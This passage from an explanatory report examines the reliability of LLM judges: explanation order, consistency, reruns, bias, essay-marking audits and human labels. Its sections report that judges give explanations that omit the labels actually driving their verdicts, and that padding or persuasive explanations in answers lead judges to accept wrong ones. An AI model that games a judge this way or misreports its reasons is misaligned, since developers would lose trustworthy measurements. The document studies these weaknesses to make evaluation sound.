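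Chen and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so their results don't show that the harsher scores were more accurate. The effect also depended on special rules elsewhere in the prompt, such as giving the number of issues more weight than their impact. When the researchers removed these rules for one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the order made less difference.

Many newer judges are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Such a judge has already reasoned by the time it prints anything, so it should matter less whether it prints its score before or after its explanation. The newer experiments described below mostly compare judges with and without reasoning, so they don't establish how much that order still matters.

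### Consistency with and without reasons

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence in favour of explanations. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and the pair counts as inconsistent if the two verdicts don't match. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so the differences are subtle.

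In the main runs, 13 judges each wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. The table shows the percentage of inconsistent pairs for six of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, with reasons | Easy, without | Hard, with reasons | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
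| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues suggest that weak judges need to explain their scores on hard items, while the best judges don't. The results fit this only loosely, since GPT-4o mini was the second least consistent judge on the hard set but improved when it stopped explaining. A judge's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether explanations will make it more consistent.

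Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. Feng and colleagues found that less consistent judges tended to make more errors (a rank correlation of 0.89), but they compared different judges, not the same judge with and without explanations.

When several copies of one model debated each pair before a verdict, consistency fell in three of four tests. A simpler method, in which the judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, cut inconsistency on the hard set by 16%. Without fixed criteria, judges seemed to change their standards from one pair to the next.

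Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen 3 models judging with and without reasoning first. They used RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy from about 79% to 90%. Most of the increase came from difficult chat questions (60% to 79%) and reasoning problems (77% to 96%).

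They also tried to bias this model by swapping the answers, claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributing one to ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert, adding an irrelevant sentence, or padding the worse answer. Verdicts stayed the same about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. Padding changed the most verdicts, leaving 83% the same with reasoning and 74% without.

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on two of the four categories even when it reasoned. On safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 95% with a written rubric and no reasoning, and 88% with reasoning and no rubric. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because safety judgments depend on following a specific policy, which a rubric can spell out.

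These results support having the judge reason before its verdict, which is not quite the same as publishing an explanation. A developer can let the judge reason, keep only the score, and still get any improvement in consistency.

### What the reasons leave out

An explanation is faithful if it reports what affected the score. Researchers can test this by changing something irrelevant, such as a label, and checking whether the score changes and whether the explanation mentions the label.

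*The Silent Judge* labelled answers by source and as new or old. Both judges ranked the source "Expert" highest, followed by "Human", "LLM" and "Unknown". Their justifications almost never mentioned the new and old labels, and credited the content of the answers instead. Omitting a label is correct when it made no difference to the verdict, but swapping the new and old labels often changed the verdict, so many of the explanations must have been incomplete. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) similarly concludes that judges often decide consistently but for reasons they don't acknowledge.

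Conversely, a label can change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a model write two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was really better. They labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, then swapped the labels. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose between the paraphrases. Even when a verdict stayed the same, the judges largely rewrote their explanations.

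According to an automatic similarity measure, the new wording matched the label about 43% of the time for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 10% or less for the other three judges. The first two judges often gave reasons that fitted a label that hadn't changed their decision.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the judge first writes locked notes, which it can't edit, on each criterion, with quotations from the texts. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone. When the researchers showed judges false labels and later revealed the true ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts without locked notes and 5% to 22% with them.

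Some of that stability probably comes from ties. When no labels were shown, judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs a tie, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two equal summaries, but a judge that calls many ties could miss a small real gain.

Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, without locking any notes, made it easier to sway. Padding one summary shifted verdicts towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 when the judge gave a direct verdict and at most 2 when its notes were locked. Giving a summary a more confident tone had similar effects. But the printed criteria prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so this result is weak evidence about judges that work through the criteria first. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and all five judges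 were small.

Explanations expose some biases but not others. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but their explanations didn't mention a bias that appeared when they were told an answer had been refined.

A judge's stated reasons can therefore suggest what to test, but the absence of a suspicious reason doesn't show that the gain is real. Suppose the judge passes 36 items under the new configuration that it failed under the baseline, and 20 of its explanations praise the clear layout. The developer can test the effect of layout by putting the baseline's answers into the same layout and scoring them again. Even if all 36 explanations praise accuracy, the layout may still have produced the gain.

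### When the explanation changes the score

An explanation can create a false gain in four ways. The judge's own explanation can change its score, guide the system being improved, or sway the people who check the verdicts. An explanation in the answer being judged can also persuade the judge.

Direct evidence shows that a judge's own reasons change its scores. This affects a gain only if the change is larger for one configuration than for the other, which happens most simply when a team changes the judge prompt between the two runs. If a team had used the June version of GPT-4 to score its old dialogues with reasons first and its new ones with the score first, the average problem score would have fallen by about 2 points out of 10 even if the dialogues were identical.

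It can also happen with a single prompt, if writing reasons makes the judge react more strongly to something that differs between the configurations. For example, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 react more strongly to a low earlier score. None of the experiments on order or consistency measured how explanations change the gain between two configurations, so a developer has to test this for each case.

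### Explanations as feedback

Some systems send the judge's comments back to the model that wrote the answer, which then revises it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tested this on a task with known answers. A model converted pictures of tables into HTML, the code used for web pages. The same model then judged the result, scoring it from 0 to 100 and listing errors. The system revised each table seven times. Kim measured accuracy by comparing each version with the correct table, which neither the system nor the judge saw.

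Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 tables from financial reports and hardly changed on 272 tables from a wider range of documents. When the judge's score and the true accuracy both changed between versions, they moved in the same direction 65% of the time on the financial tables and 45% of the time on the others. A developer who reported a rise in the judge's score as an improvement would often have been wrong.

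Kim examined 48 of the judge's comments. A language model counted 28 that conflicted with the correct table, and Kim, labelling them blind, counted 34. The sample was chosen to cover tables with different outcomes, so these figures don't estimate how often the judge was wrong overall. Most of the conflicts were about conventions for writing tables. In one example, the correct table had a section label in an ordinary cell. The judge called this an error, and the system turned the label into a heading across the whole table. That format might be sensible, but it didn't follow the benchmark's convention.

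Accuracy fell in 13 of the 16 cases where the system acted on a comment that conflicted with the correct table, and rose in 11 of the 12 cases where it acted on a correct comment. Yet removing the comments didn't help on average. On the 99 tables that Kim ran both ways, accuracy fell by 0.012 whether the system received comments or only a general request to improve. Individual tables differed by 0.04 on average between the two runs, so the comments helped some tables and hurt others by about the same amount.

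Kim concludes that asking for an improvement was enough to cause the damage, because the system rewrote parts that were already correct. In runs without the judge's comments, telling the system to leave the structure alone unless the picture clearly showed a mistake cut severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%.

The judge's scores were also inconsistent. Kim had it score 312 outputs three times each, and all three scores agreed in 68.6% of cases. Most disagreements were small, but even small ones matter when a system chooses between similar versions. The same version or versions came top all three times for only 41% of the tables.

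This is direct evidence that a judge's comments can be wrong and that following them can do harm, but it doesn't show that the comments created a false gain. Kim cites two studies that come closer to showing that. In an essay-revision experiment by Pan and colleagues, the model's scores diverged from human scores, and in a study by Zhou, training against a judge without reference answers raised its pass rate while accuracy stagnated. Optimizing for a judge's score can have this effect even if the judge writes no comments. With or without comments, the developer can measure the final gain with something that wasn't used in the revisions, such as an answer key, human graders, or a judge from another developer.

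### Explanations shown to human checkers

Developers often ask people to check a sample of a judge's verdicts. If the checkers read the judge's reasons first, a fluent argument may persuade them to accept a verdict they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose checkers disagree with the judge on 20 of 100 items when they see only the answers, but on 8 when they read the reasons first. Agreement would rise from 80% to 92% although the judge was no better, and a false gain based on its verdicts would look well supported.

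This worry is plausible but has no direct evidence, because none of the studies in this section compared people who had seen a judge's reasons with people who hadn't. Explanations could also help, since a good one can point out an error that a tired reader would miss. Checkers can get that benefit at little risk if they record their own verdict before reading the judge's reasons, then note any change. The first verdicts show how far people agree with the judge independently, and the changes show how much its explanations sway them.

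### Persuasive explanations in the answers

The most direct evidence that an explanation can create a false gain comes from explanations included in the answers being judged. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that can read images. Each judge saw a picture, a question and an answer, and decided without an answer key whether the answer was right. The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only its explanation.

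| Explanation with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart showed no clear change on average, and overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed that the judges were accepting more wrong answers.

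The effect on a gain is much larger. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, adding step-by-step reasoning to the same answers raises the average judge's pass rate, in points, by

$$11.6\,p + 13.8\,(1-p)$$

The increase is between 11.6 and 13.8 points whatever the true accuracy. On 200 items with half the answers correct, about 25 more would pass. A developer who added "explain your reasoning" to the judge's prompt could see a gain of about 13 points with the same answers.

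The effect depends heavily on the judge. If half the answers were correct, the pass rate would rise by about 23 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 5 for GPT-5.4, but fall by about 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations.

An explanation made judges more likely to accept an answer only if it supported that particular answer. Vague explanations with nothing specific to the question made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain justifications.

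Persuasive explanations misled the judges less on questions they could answer correctly, but still misled them. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Adding persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to 77%. The effect also persisted when Cai and colleagues asked the judges to reason before giving a verdict. The two best instructions they tried told the judge to decide conservatively or to answer the question itself first. Compared with giving explanations without such an instruction, these raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%, respectively, but the instruction to decide conservatively had almost no effect on some judges.

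The judges in these tests had no reference answers. A judge with an answer key should be harder to mislead, because it can check the final answer against the key. The tests also all used questions about images, but the problem probably isn't limited to images, since Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which persuasive wording raised the scores of wrong solutions.

To check for this, the developer removes the explanations from both configurations' stored answers and has the judge score only the final answers. A prompt that asks for reasoning can also improve the answers themselves, and the gain from better answers should remain. If a 15-point gain shrinks to 3 points, most of it came from showing the judge the explanations. This check doesn't work when the explanation is part of the product, as with a tutoring system, so someone has to check whether the explanations are correct.

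### Comparing gains under three judge prompts

A developer can test whether the judge's explanations produced a gain by having the judge score the same stored answers from both configurations under three prompts. The judge gives reasons before the score under the first prompt, after the score under the second, and not at all under the third. Everything else stays the same, including the judge's version, the criteria and the scale. For 200 items, this takes 1,200 judgments and no new answers from the system being tested.

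The important comparison is between the gains, not the raw scores. The table gives pass rates for a hypothetical baseline and two possible results for a new configuration.

| What the judge writes | Baseline | New, case A | Gain, case A | New, case B | Gain, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then score | 50% | 65% | 15 | 65% | 15 |
| Score, then reasons | 58% | 72% | 14 | 62% | 4 |
| Score only | 59% | 73% | 14 | 62% | 3 |

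In case A, the judge is about 8 points stricter when it writes its reasons before the score, but this affects both configurations almost equally, so the explanations did not produce the gain. In case B, most of the gain appears only when the reasons come first. Asking for reasons after the score makes little difference, so the cause must be the written reasons rather than the request for them.

The gains will usually differ slightly by chance. For each item, the developer can subtract the baseline's verdict from the new configuration's under each of two prompts and compare the results. If the two results differ by one on 60 of the 200 items, the difference between the gains has a standard error of about $\sqrt{60}/200$, or 3.9 points. The 12-point difference in case B is about three standard errors, while a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

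If writing reasons shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, the difference between two configurations' average scores stays the same, but the difference between their pass rates can change. As an extreme example, suppose the pass mark is 4 out of 5, every baseline answer gets 4.1 and every new answer gets 4.5. All the answers pass, so the gain in pass rate is zero. If writing reasons lowers every score by 0.3, all the baseline answers fail and all the new ones still pass, for an apparent gain of 100 percentage points. The difference between the average scores is 0.4 in both cases. If the judge gives graded scores, the developer should therefore compare the average scores as well as the pass rates.

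Prompting a reasoning-model judge for only a score doesn't stop it from reasoning first. The developer has to switch the reasoning off or set it as low as the provider allows. If neither is possible, the test only shows the effect of the printed explanation.

The test doesn't show which of two different gains is right. In case B, the reasons may have helped the judge detect a real improvement that it missed when it answered at once, as the higher accuracy of the reasoning judges on RewardBench suggests. Or they may have made it respond more to the tone of the new answers. People can check by reading the items where the judge's preference between the two configurations changes with the prompt, without seeing the judge's reasons or knowing which configuration wrote each answer.

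## Whether repeating an evaluation makes its result more credible

How much a repeated evaluation adds to a result's credibility depends on what changes between the two runs. Developers who doubt a 15-point gain often run the same evaluation again. If the gain disappears, they have found a good reason to doubt the first result with little effort. If the gain reappears, it could still come from a faulty grader or a biased judge, which would produce the same error in every run.

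### How far single runs differ

The case for repeating an evaluation is strongest when the test is small. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports running each of nine small reasoning models 20 times, changing only the random seed. One model's score could vary by up to 15 points, or four to five problems, on AIME-24, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. The 15 points is probably the gap between a model's lowest and highest runs, not a standard deviation as the paper says, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent pass-or-fail answers can't exceed about 9 points. Over 20 runs, a 15-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 4 points.

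Settings that people rarely report also affected scores. Changing only the temperature changed average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed the AIME-24 score by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If each cluster's score was an average over ten seeds, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 points between the highest and lowest of the five scores, so the hardware or its software probably contributed to the larger gaps.

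The researchers then retested published methods under one standard setup. For models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the improvements from reinforcement learning all fell within the range of scores the starting model produced with different seeds. The researchers concluded that these methods don't significantly outperform the starting model, and recommended at least ten runs on tests this small.

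Comparing a 4-point gain with the 15-point range of single runs is a little unfair to the methods, because single runs vary much more than averages of ten. With a standard deviation of 4 points per run, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of 1.8 points from reruns, so a 4-point gain would stand out from that noise. The bigger problem is that a 4-point gain on AIME-24 amounts to about one question out of 30, and rerunning the evaluation doesn't add questions.

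The scores LLM judges give also vary between runs. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open-weight judges rate the same answers ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The most stable judges gave their own most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%. Because most scores were near the top of the scale, even a one-point change could reverse the order of two answers.

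Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between repeated runs but doesn't remove it on commercial services. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' saved answers to 500 prompts, with the temperature at zero and each pair shown in both orders. Three identical runs gave similar overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average, two runs gave different results (win, loss or tie) for 21.2% of the prompts.

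Most of these changes cancelled out, with 56 prompts moving towards one model and 49 towards the other between the first two runs. Judge noise of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain a 15-point gain on several hundred items. It matters more when a developer uses individual verdicts, for example to identify the items that a new prompt fixed. The unstable verdicts were mostly close calls. The verdict changed on a rerun for 43% of the prompts that the judge had scored as an exact tie in a separate run, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. Even the 1-point change in the overall score was enough to move the model from 11th to 7th and back to 11th out of 28 on a leaderboard.

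### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose a developer runs each of $n$ items $k$ times and averages all the scores. Each score is the sum of four parts: the true performance $\mu$ on the kind of item the claim is about, a bias $b$ that affects every run, a part that depends on the item, and a part that changes from run to run. If the items are independent, and so are the runs, the expected squared error of the average $\bar{x}$ is

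$$E\left[(\bar{x}-\mu)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{nk}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between items and $\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}$ is the variance between runs of the same item. More reruns shrink only the rerun term, while more items shrink both variance terms. Neither reduces the bias. If the claim is only about these items, the item term drops out and reruns become more useful. If a slow server or a similar problem affects all the items in a run together, the formula needs another term, which more runs would shrink but more items would not.

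The same formula works for a gain if each score is the difference between the two configurations on an item. In the example with the faulty grader, the gain was 15 points on 200 items, with 36 fixes and 6 breaks. The grader had added 10 of those points. The variance of the differences is about 0.19, and the table assumes that half of that variance comes from the items and half from reruns.

| Design | Answers per configuration | Typical error from chance | Typical error including the grader |
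|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run | 200 | 3.1 points | 10.5 points |
| 200 items, ten runs | 2,000 | 2.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 2,000 items, one run | 2,000 | 1.0 point | 10.0 points |

For the same number of answers, adding new items reduces chance error far more than rerunning the old ones. Neither helps much here, because the grader causes nearly all the error. More data can even make the result more misleading, because a narrower confidence interval looks more trustworthy even when it excludes the correct figure. The correct figure here is 5 points, but the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 21 points with 200 items and one run, and from about 13 to 17 with 2,000 items.

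Measurements of real judges show the same pattern. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) splits judges' errors in ranking answers into variance and bias. Repeating the judging more times steadily reduced the variance, but some bias remained. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates the effects of the question, the model's answer and the judge's general leniency. On MT-Bench, the question contributed the most variation to a single score. Averaging over many questions removes most of that variation but doesn't reduce the effect of one judge's leniency, which accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score under the default setup. More capable models' answers also varied less from run to run, so rerunning a strong model may help a developer less than rerunning a weak one.

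A rerun is still worth doing, because failure to repeat is strong evidence that a gain was luck. Suppose a developer thinks a gain has a 30% chance of being luck, a 50% chance of being a fault or a judge artefact, and a 20% chance of being real. Suppose also that a rerun would show a similar gain 2% of the time if the first was luck and 95% of the time otherwise. If the gain doesn't repeat, the probability that it was luck rises to 89%. If it does repeat, the probability of luck falls to 1%, that of a fault or artefact rises to 71%, and that of a real improvement rises to 28%. The gain is then somewhat more credible, but a fault or artefact is still two and a half times as likely as a real improvement, as it was before the rerun.

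### Four kinds of repetition

People use "rerun" to mean several different things. A developer can have the judge score the saved answers again, run the whole system again on the same items, run it on new items, or ask another team to rebuild the test. The last column of the table shows the gain each would produce in the example with the faulty grader, if the other 5 points are real.

| What the developer repeats | What can differ from the first run | Errors it can expose | Gain in the example |
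|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring of saved answers | The judge's random choices | Unstable verdicts | 15 points |
| The whole run on the same items | Also the system's answers and the servers | Lucky answers, time-outs | About 15 points |
| The whole run on new items | Also the questions | Lucky items, tuning to the test, leaked answers | About 15 points |
| The test, rebuilt by another team | Also the harness, grader and answer key | Bugs, wrong keys, unreported settings | About 5 points |

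Rescoring saved answers is the easiest way to repeat an evaluation, but it doesn't test whether the system would answer as well again. Running the whole system again does test this, and it also reveals problems such as a server timeout during the baseline's run. If both runs happen on the same afternoon, though, the same server problem may affect both.

Testing on new problems can show that a system has adapted to an old test, and can remove the luck involved in choosing the best of many configurations. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on the 2025 edition of AIME than on the 2024 one, which rerunning the 2024 problems would not have revealed. Harder problems would also lower the scores, so the useful comparison is with other models on the same new problems. Models trained on worked examples had a smaller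 drop.

Rebuilding an evaluation tests only the parts that the second team builds again. If the team downloads the first team's code, it may find a missing setting or a dependence on particular hardware, but it will inherit any fault in the grader. If it writes its own grader but uses the same judge model, that model's preferences will still affect the scores. If the two teams get different results, the difference doesn't show which team is right. They have to compare results item by item, which is usually how they find the bug.

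One developer working alone can make a small change to how an evaluation is built by replacing only the judge. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared this with ordinary reruns in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration. They had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times, then had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 each score a common set of 200. Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of one judge.

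The judges disagreed because they applied different standards. When rating whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o mini tended to reject anything the source didn't state explicitly, even if the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Rerunning either judge ten times would give a precise average under that judge's standard, but wouldn't help a developer decide which standard fits the claim.

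### Judges that are consistently wrong

Norman and colleagues ran the largest study of how consistency relates to bias, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. For 16 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times at a temperature of zero, with caching turned off so that each run produced a new response.

Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, at 19.2 points, and was also the most consistent judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. One would expect this combination from a judge with a consistent bias, though Norman and colleagues call it a paradox.

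High consistency doesn't imply high bias either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977 and a position bias of only 3.8 points. Reliability and position bias are different properties, so Norman and colleagues recommend reporting both, with at least three repeated runs and both answer orders.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared ratings from two small judge models with ratings from people. GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge rated it three times.

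| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with the human average | Average excess over the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was further from the human ratings on both measures. Two judges are too few to establish a trend, and both are much weaker than the models most developers would now use. The human ratings are also surprisingly uniform for open-ended answers, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. But because the raters agreed so closely, disagreement among them can't explain the judges' low correlations.

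A judge can also become more repeatable by getting worse at telling answers apart. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return only a verdict and dropped several other instructions, the share of prompts whose verdict changed on a rerun fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, while the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Without correct answers to compare with, nobody can tell whether the extra ties were better judgments or missed differences.

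### An audit of judges as essay markers

Exam boards have long known that two markers can rank essays in the same order while one gives much lower marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* applies their methods to language models. The researcher fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then had 12 judges from four providers score 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained people had each scored. One judge became unavailable before the English part.

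On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 below it. The correlations between the judges' scores and the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every essay's score doesn't change the correlation, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would miss this difference.

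The human scores came from essay-correction websites that published one set of scores per essay, and errors in those scores lower every judge's correlation with them. The English essays allow a better comparison because two people marked them. Depending on the essay set, the best judges' correlations with one marker ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, while the two markers' correlations with each other ranged from 0.62 to 0.77.

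The judges were easily consistent with themselves. The study measured this with dependability, the share of the variance in a judge's scores that comes from differences between essays and not from reruns:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}/k}$$

Nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. The formula for dependability doesn't use human scores, so a judge that is 189 points too harsh can still get a perfect value. Much of the variation between reruns came from the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the cheaper judges had a dependability of 0.90 to 1.00 with one run, but every judge's severity stayed within 9 points of its earlier level. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

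The standard for accuracy was the typical difference between the two human markers. The best judge beat it on one of the four sets of English essays and missed it on the other three. On one set, the best judge's typical error was 3.54 points, compared with a difference of 1.88 between the two markers.

The audit's figures also show that reruns reduce uncertainty very little. Suppose one of these judges, picked at random, scores 200 Portuguese essays once each. Variation between reruns contributes about 3 points of uncertainty to the average, the choice of essays about 9, and the judge's severity about 64. Ten reruns would reduce the 3 points to 1 without changing the other two.

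If a judge is equally severe in both runs, its severity shifts both scores by the same amount and doesn't affect the gain, but this no longer holds if the judge changes between the runs. All five version changes the study examined moved the scores. The largest shift was a drop of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which would have made a school's students appear to get much worse even if the essays were the same.

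A judge's severity can also depend on the quality of the essay. On two of the English sets, every judge was more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, which would make a real improvement look smaller. On a third set, most judges were more generous to strong essays, which would make it look larger. In either case, scoring both configurations with the same judge doesn't remove the error.

A small number of human scores reduced the error more than reruns could. The researcher used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's average offset, subtracted it, and tested the corrected scores on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, and using only ten essays reduced it to 167. The remaining errors came mostly from judges and people disagreeing about particular essays, which a single offset can't fix. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had passing human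 scores but failing scores from one of the harshest judges. The correction reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed despite failing human scores.

### A judge should notice real changes and ignore the rest

Most tests of judges change something irrelevant, such as the formatting, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gave every answer the same verdict would pass all of them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a test in which a small edit changes the correct verdict, and the judge's verdict should change too. Neither test is enough alone, since a judge that changed its verdict after any edit would pass the second one.

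In one test, seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, rewriting "the drug may help patients over 60" in a more formal style shouldn't change the verdict. But if the evidence supports only that original claim, the verdict should change when the scope is widened to "the drug may help all patients" or when the claim is stated more confidently as "the drug helps patients over 60".

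A language model wrote the edits, and three people independently judged which of them made the claim stronger, without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if the majority agreed with its intended effect and its type was clear enough for people to label consistently. They kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged.

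The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose cutoffs that kept each judge's verdict unchanged after at least 90% of irrelevant edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of relevant ones. The judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of edits that widened the scope, such as from "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of edits that raised the level of confidence by removing a hedge such as "may".

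The 31.9% figure depends partly on the cutoffs. If an edit lowers a score from 8 to 6 and the cutoff is 5, the verdict stays the same even though the judge responded to the edit. Average scores might therefore reflect more real changes than verdicts do. The test also covers only one kind of judgment, so a judge that misses a deleted "may" could still be good at detecting wrong arithmetic.

These two rates can affect a measured gain even when the judge looks very stable. Suppose a new prompt improves the substance of 20 answers out of 200 and changes only the style of the other 180. At the average rates in this study, about 6 verdicts would change because of substance and about 10 because of style. If the style changes mostly favour the new prompt, more than half of the measured gain would come from style, and rerunning the judge would give roughly the same result.

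A developer can adapt the test to almost any task. They take a set of good answers and make two copies of each, one with only the layout changed and one with a deliberate error, such as a wrong number or a missing step. The judge should score the first copy about the same as the original and the second one lower. Someone has to check the edits, because it's easy to make a change that seems irrelevant but isn't. In the first version of the study by Chen and colleagues, the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known". Readers correctly thought that many of these phrases made the claim stronger, since nothing in the evidence showed that it was well known.

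### Human labels and their limits

Running a judge again can't show whether its verdicts are right, and neither can most statistics that use only those verdicts. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of ten points. The correct verdicts were known from how the answers had been constructed. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, which looks poor, but it was 0.523 for the correct verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed from one another, and in simulations it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for judges with the same error rate.

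The correct verdicts were much more useful for counting the judge's errors. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A developer who knows this can expect the judge to pass too many answers and can look for the checklist lines that cause it.

When no correct answers exist, blind human labels are usually the best substitute. Readers score both configurations' answers to a random sample of items without knowing which configuration produced each answer or how the judge scored it. The developer then compares the gain in the readers' scores with the gain in the judge's scores on the same items. Suppose each answer is scored 0 or 1, and the gain on 100 items is 15 percentage points by the judge's scores and 3 by the readers'. If the two gains differ by 1 on 30 of the items and match on the rest,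 the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Human labels also contain errors, which follow the same formula as a judge's. Adding readers reduces the random part of the error, but not the part that comes from a preference they all share. Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple program could predict the labels in five public collections from the answers' surface features alone. When it saw both answers in a pair, it correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Guessing would get about half right, so 55% is only slightly better than chance, and good answers may in fact be longer or better organized. But a judge that shared the readers' preference for surface features would agree with such labels without being any better at judging content.

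The way people report agreement can also mislead. Norman and colleagues warn that an agreement of about 85% with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judge and the people gave the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to this correction. But if chance agreement is one in three, as they estimate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which the percentage excludes and kappa seems to include. Developers who quote an agreement figure should therefore say how they handled ties.

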